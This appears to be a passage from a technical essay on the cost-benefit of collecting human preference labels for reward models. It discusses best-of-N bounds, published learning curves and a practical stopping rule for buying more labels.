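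A bound from Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, helps to connect the two. They measure how often a policy's responses beat the reference model's, and let ε be the share of pairs from the reference model that the reward model misorders. Best-of-N's shortfall in win rate against a target policy is at most a constant times

N · ε · log(1/ε) + (the part of the target policy that best-of-N can't imitate)

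The second term is the amount by which the target policy's probabilities exceed N/log(1/ε) times the reference model's. The developer can keep the first term small by letting N grow roughly as 1/ε.

Suppose ε falls as 1/√n. The developer can then search among roughly √n responses, and if true rewards are normally distributed, the best of √n draws is about s · √(log n) above the mean. If ε fell as some other power of n, the best reward would still grow as √(log n), but with a different constant. The size of a safe search grows quickly with more labels, but larger searches find only slightly better responses. Doubling the number of responses searched, N, from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the expected best reward from 3.24 to 3.44 standard deviations above the mean.

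This argument explains the shape of the curve, but we can't use it to choose N. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, yet for a reward model that misorders 5% of pairs, the first term already exceeds 1 when N is 7. The bound is this loose because it allows for the worst case, in which every error affects the highest-scoring responses.

### The value of the next label

Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises √(log n) from 3.55 to 3.86, or about 9%. The extra 2.7 million human labels would cost between $2.7 million and $27 million at Lambert's prices. The true reward may not rise by exactly 9%, because the fitted curves also include a constant, so it is safer to compare the gain with the improvement already observed. The tenfold increase would add about 30% as much reward as going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons did, or 37% if reward grows with log n instead.

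A developer should stop collecting labels when one more adds less value than it costs. To find that point, the developer has to put a dollar value on the improvement from more labels, for example by assuming that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is worth $10 million.

| Price of a label | Stop at, if gain follows √(log n) | Stop at, if gain follows log n |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |
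| $5 | 280,000 | 320,000 |
| $10 | 140,000 | 160,000 |

The choice between the two curves hardly changes how many labels are worth buying, but the price changes it much more. The value of an additional label falls roughly as 1/n, so halving the price or doubling the value of the improvement nearly doubles the number worth buying.

### Millions of real preferences

On real preference data, a reward model's loss follows a smooth curve only for some criteria. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, into 15 million comparisons. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured their logistic loss on three kinds of test.

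| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a factual error planted in a good answer | Loss fell as a power of n for every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a mathematics problem | Loss fell consistently only for the largest model |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer a chatbot user preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

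The researchers suspect that the subjective tests reward some qualities that the forum votes don't. As the dataset grew, the reward models relied less on length. At first they were right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. After that, the first figure stayed about the same and the second kept rising. This improvement would lower a model's score on a test whose judges like long answers. But even after adjustment for length and formatting, the subjective losses didn't fall with more data, so style can't be the whole explanation.

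The judge also affected when extra data stopped helping. When the largest reward model picked the best of 256 responses, its results on AlpacaEval, which asks an AI judge for the better output, peaked at 600,000 comparisons. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, they kept improving until 10 million. A developer who used only AlpacaEval would have stopped at 6% of the comparisons that improved results on Arena Hard.

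The contrast is similar for labels collected specifically for reward models. Wang and colleagues also trained 72-billion-parameter models on existing preference datasets without the forum data. A model trained on 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 agreed with chatbot users on 64.8% of pairs, and one trained on the 800,000 in RLHFlow agreed on 68.1%. On mathematics problems, the scores were 69.9% and 79.4%. With over a hundred times more data, agreement with users was only 3.3 percentage points higher, although the datasets differ in more than size and noise in the users' votes limits how high that agreement can go.

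Adding more low-quality labels can fail to improve a reward model at all. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets to the initial training set didn't improve its reward model, but adding comparisons filtered with human-guided checks did. A model trained on about 290,000 comparisons from the filtered mixture beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the rejected labels and adding those comparisons back helped further, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

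The same project tested how much help annotators need. Its initial reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. When annotators also had search engines, AI assistants and guidelines for each pair, the score rose to 74.2. At that stage, a developer would have gained more by paying annotators to judge more carefully than by buying more labels.

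### A stopping rule

Since neither theory nor published curves give a number that applies to every dataset, developers have to measure their own learning curve, which plots a reward model's accuracy against the number of labels it learned from. They can do this with the labels they already have:

1. Before training, set aside 4,000 random pairs of responses from the current policy, on prompts that don't appear in the training data. Have the usual annotators judge all of them and experts check 1,000.
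2. Train reward models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training labels. Choose the subsets at random by prompt, and repeat the smaller ones several times.
3. Plot accuracy on the annotators' labels and on the experts' labels, with each doubling of the training data the same distance apart.
4. Estimate the improvement from the next doubling.
5. Buy more labels only if an optimistic estimate of that improvement is worth the price.

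The test set has to be large because the differences in accuracy are small. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, 4,000 pairs are just enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, and 1,000 pairs a difference of two points.

The gain from each doubling of the labels shows whether accuracy is approaching a limit. Suppose accuracy is 70% with 10,000 labels, 74% with 20,000 and 76% with 40,000. The second doubling adds half as much as the first, and if gains keep halving, all future doublings together will add only two more points. If accuracy is instead 70%, 72% and 74%, there is no sign of a limit, and the next doubling should add about two points again.

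Anthropic found the second pattern in its early helpfulness data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula in which each doubling of the dataset adds about one percentage point of accuracy. After 80,000 comparisons, the next point takes another 80,000 labels and the one after that another 160,000. At Lambert's prices, the first would cost $80,000 to $800,000 and the second $160,000 to $1.6 million. The formula didn't hold for a dataset of summaries, on which models with a few hundred million parameters behaved very differently from those with a few billion.

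A learning curve can flatten because annotators share a bias, because the reward model can't represent their preferences, or just because the test labels are noisy. Comparing the annotators' labels with experts' labels helps distinguish these causes.

| Accuracy on annotators' new labels | Accuracy on experts' labels | Likely cause | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Too few labels | More of the same labels |
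| Rising | Flat or falling | A bias that annotators share | Better instructions, expert labels |
| Flat, near its ceiling | Rising | Noise in the annotators' test labels | More labels, judged by the experts' curve |
| Flat, well below its ceiling | Flat | A reward model that is too small, or pairs that miss important features | A larger model or different pairs |

The ceiling is the accuracy a perfect reward model would have on the annotators' noisy labels. This is roughly 84% if annotators agree with each other 73% of the time.

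The earlier pair of datasets with 25% wrong labels shows why the experts' curve is necessary. Measured against the annotators' own labels, the dataset with a length bias looks better. Its error floor appears only on the experts' curve, where its accuracy levels off at about 75% while accuracy with the Bradley–Terry labels keeps rising.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives an example of such a floor in simulated robot tasks. Standard reward models improved only slightly between 200 and 2,000 comparisons per task, because the extra data reinforced their reliance on features that happened to accompany success. A method that also used written reasons for each preference kept improving.

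Learning curves can also be used to work out how much extra to pay for better labels. In *ResponseRank*, one method used agreement between annotators to estimate how strong each preference was. On one benchmark, it matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. With that saving, the agreement data is worth buying if it raises the cost per pair by less than about 43%.

A short plateau isn't a reason to stop collecting labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely improved until they had about 2,000 comparisons, so a curve that ends below that number is weak evidence of what more labels would do. Sudden changes can also come much later, as when the largest *WorldPM* model's training loss dropped after about 12.6 million comparisons.

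Before stopping, the developer should also check the responses the reward model selects, because even a model with 99.9% accuracy can fail in a large search. The developer can generate 256 responses to each of several hundred prompts, then have the reward models trained on half and on all of the data each pick the best of the first N, for N = 4, 16, 64 and 256. People then compare each pick with an ordinary response. If the win rate peaks at a higher level or a larger N with the full dataset, more labels are still improving the policy. If both models peak at the same win rate and N and then decline, the developer should limit the search to that N and look for the errors behind the decline. That N doesn't translate directly into a limit on KL divergence for reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach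 the same true reward.
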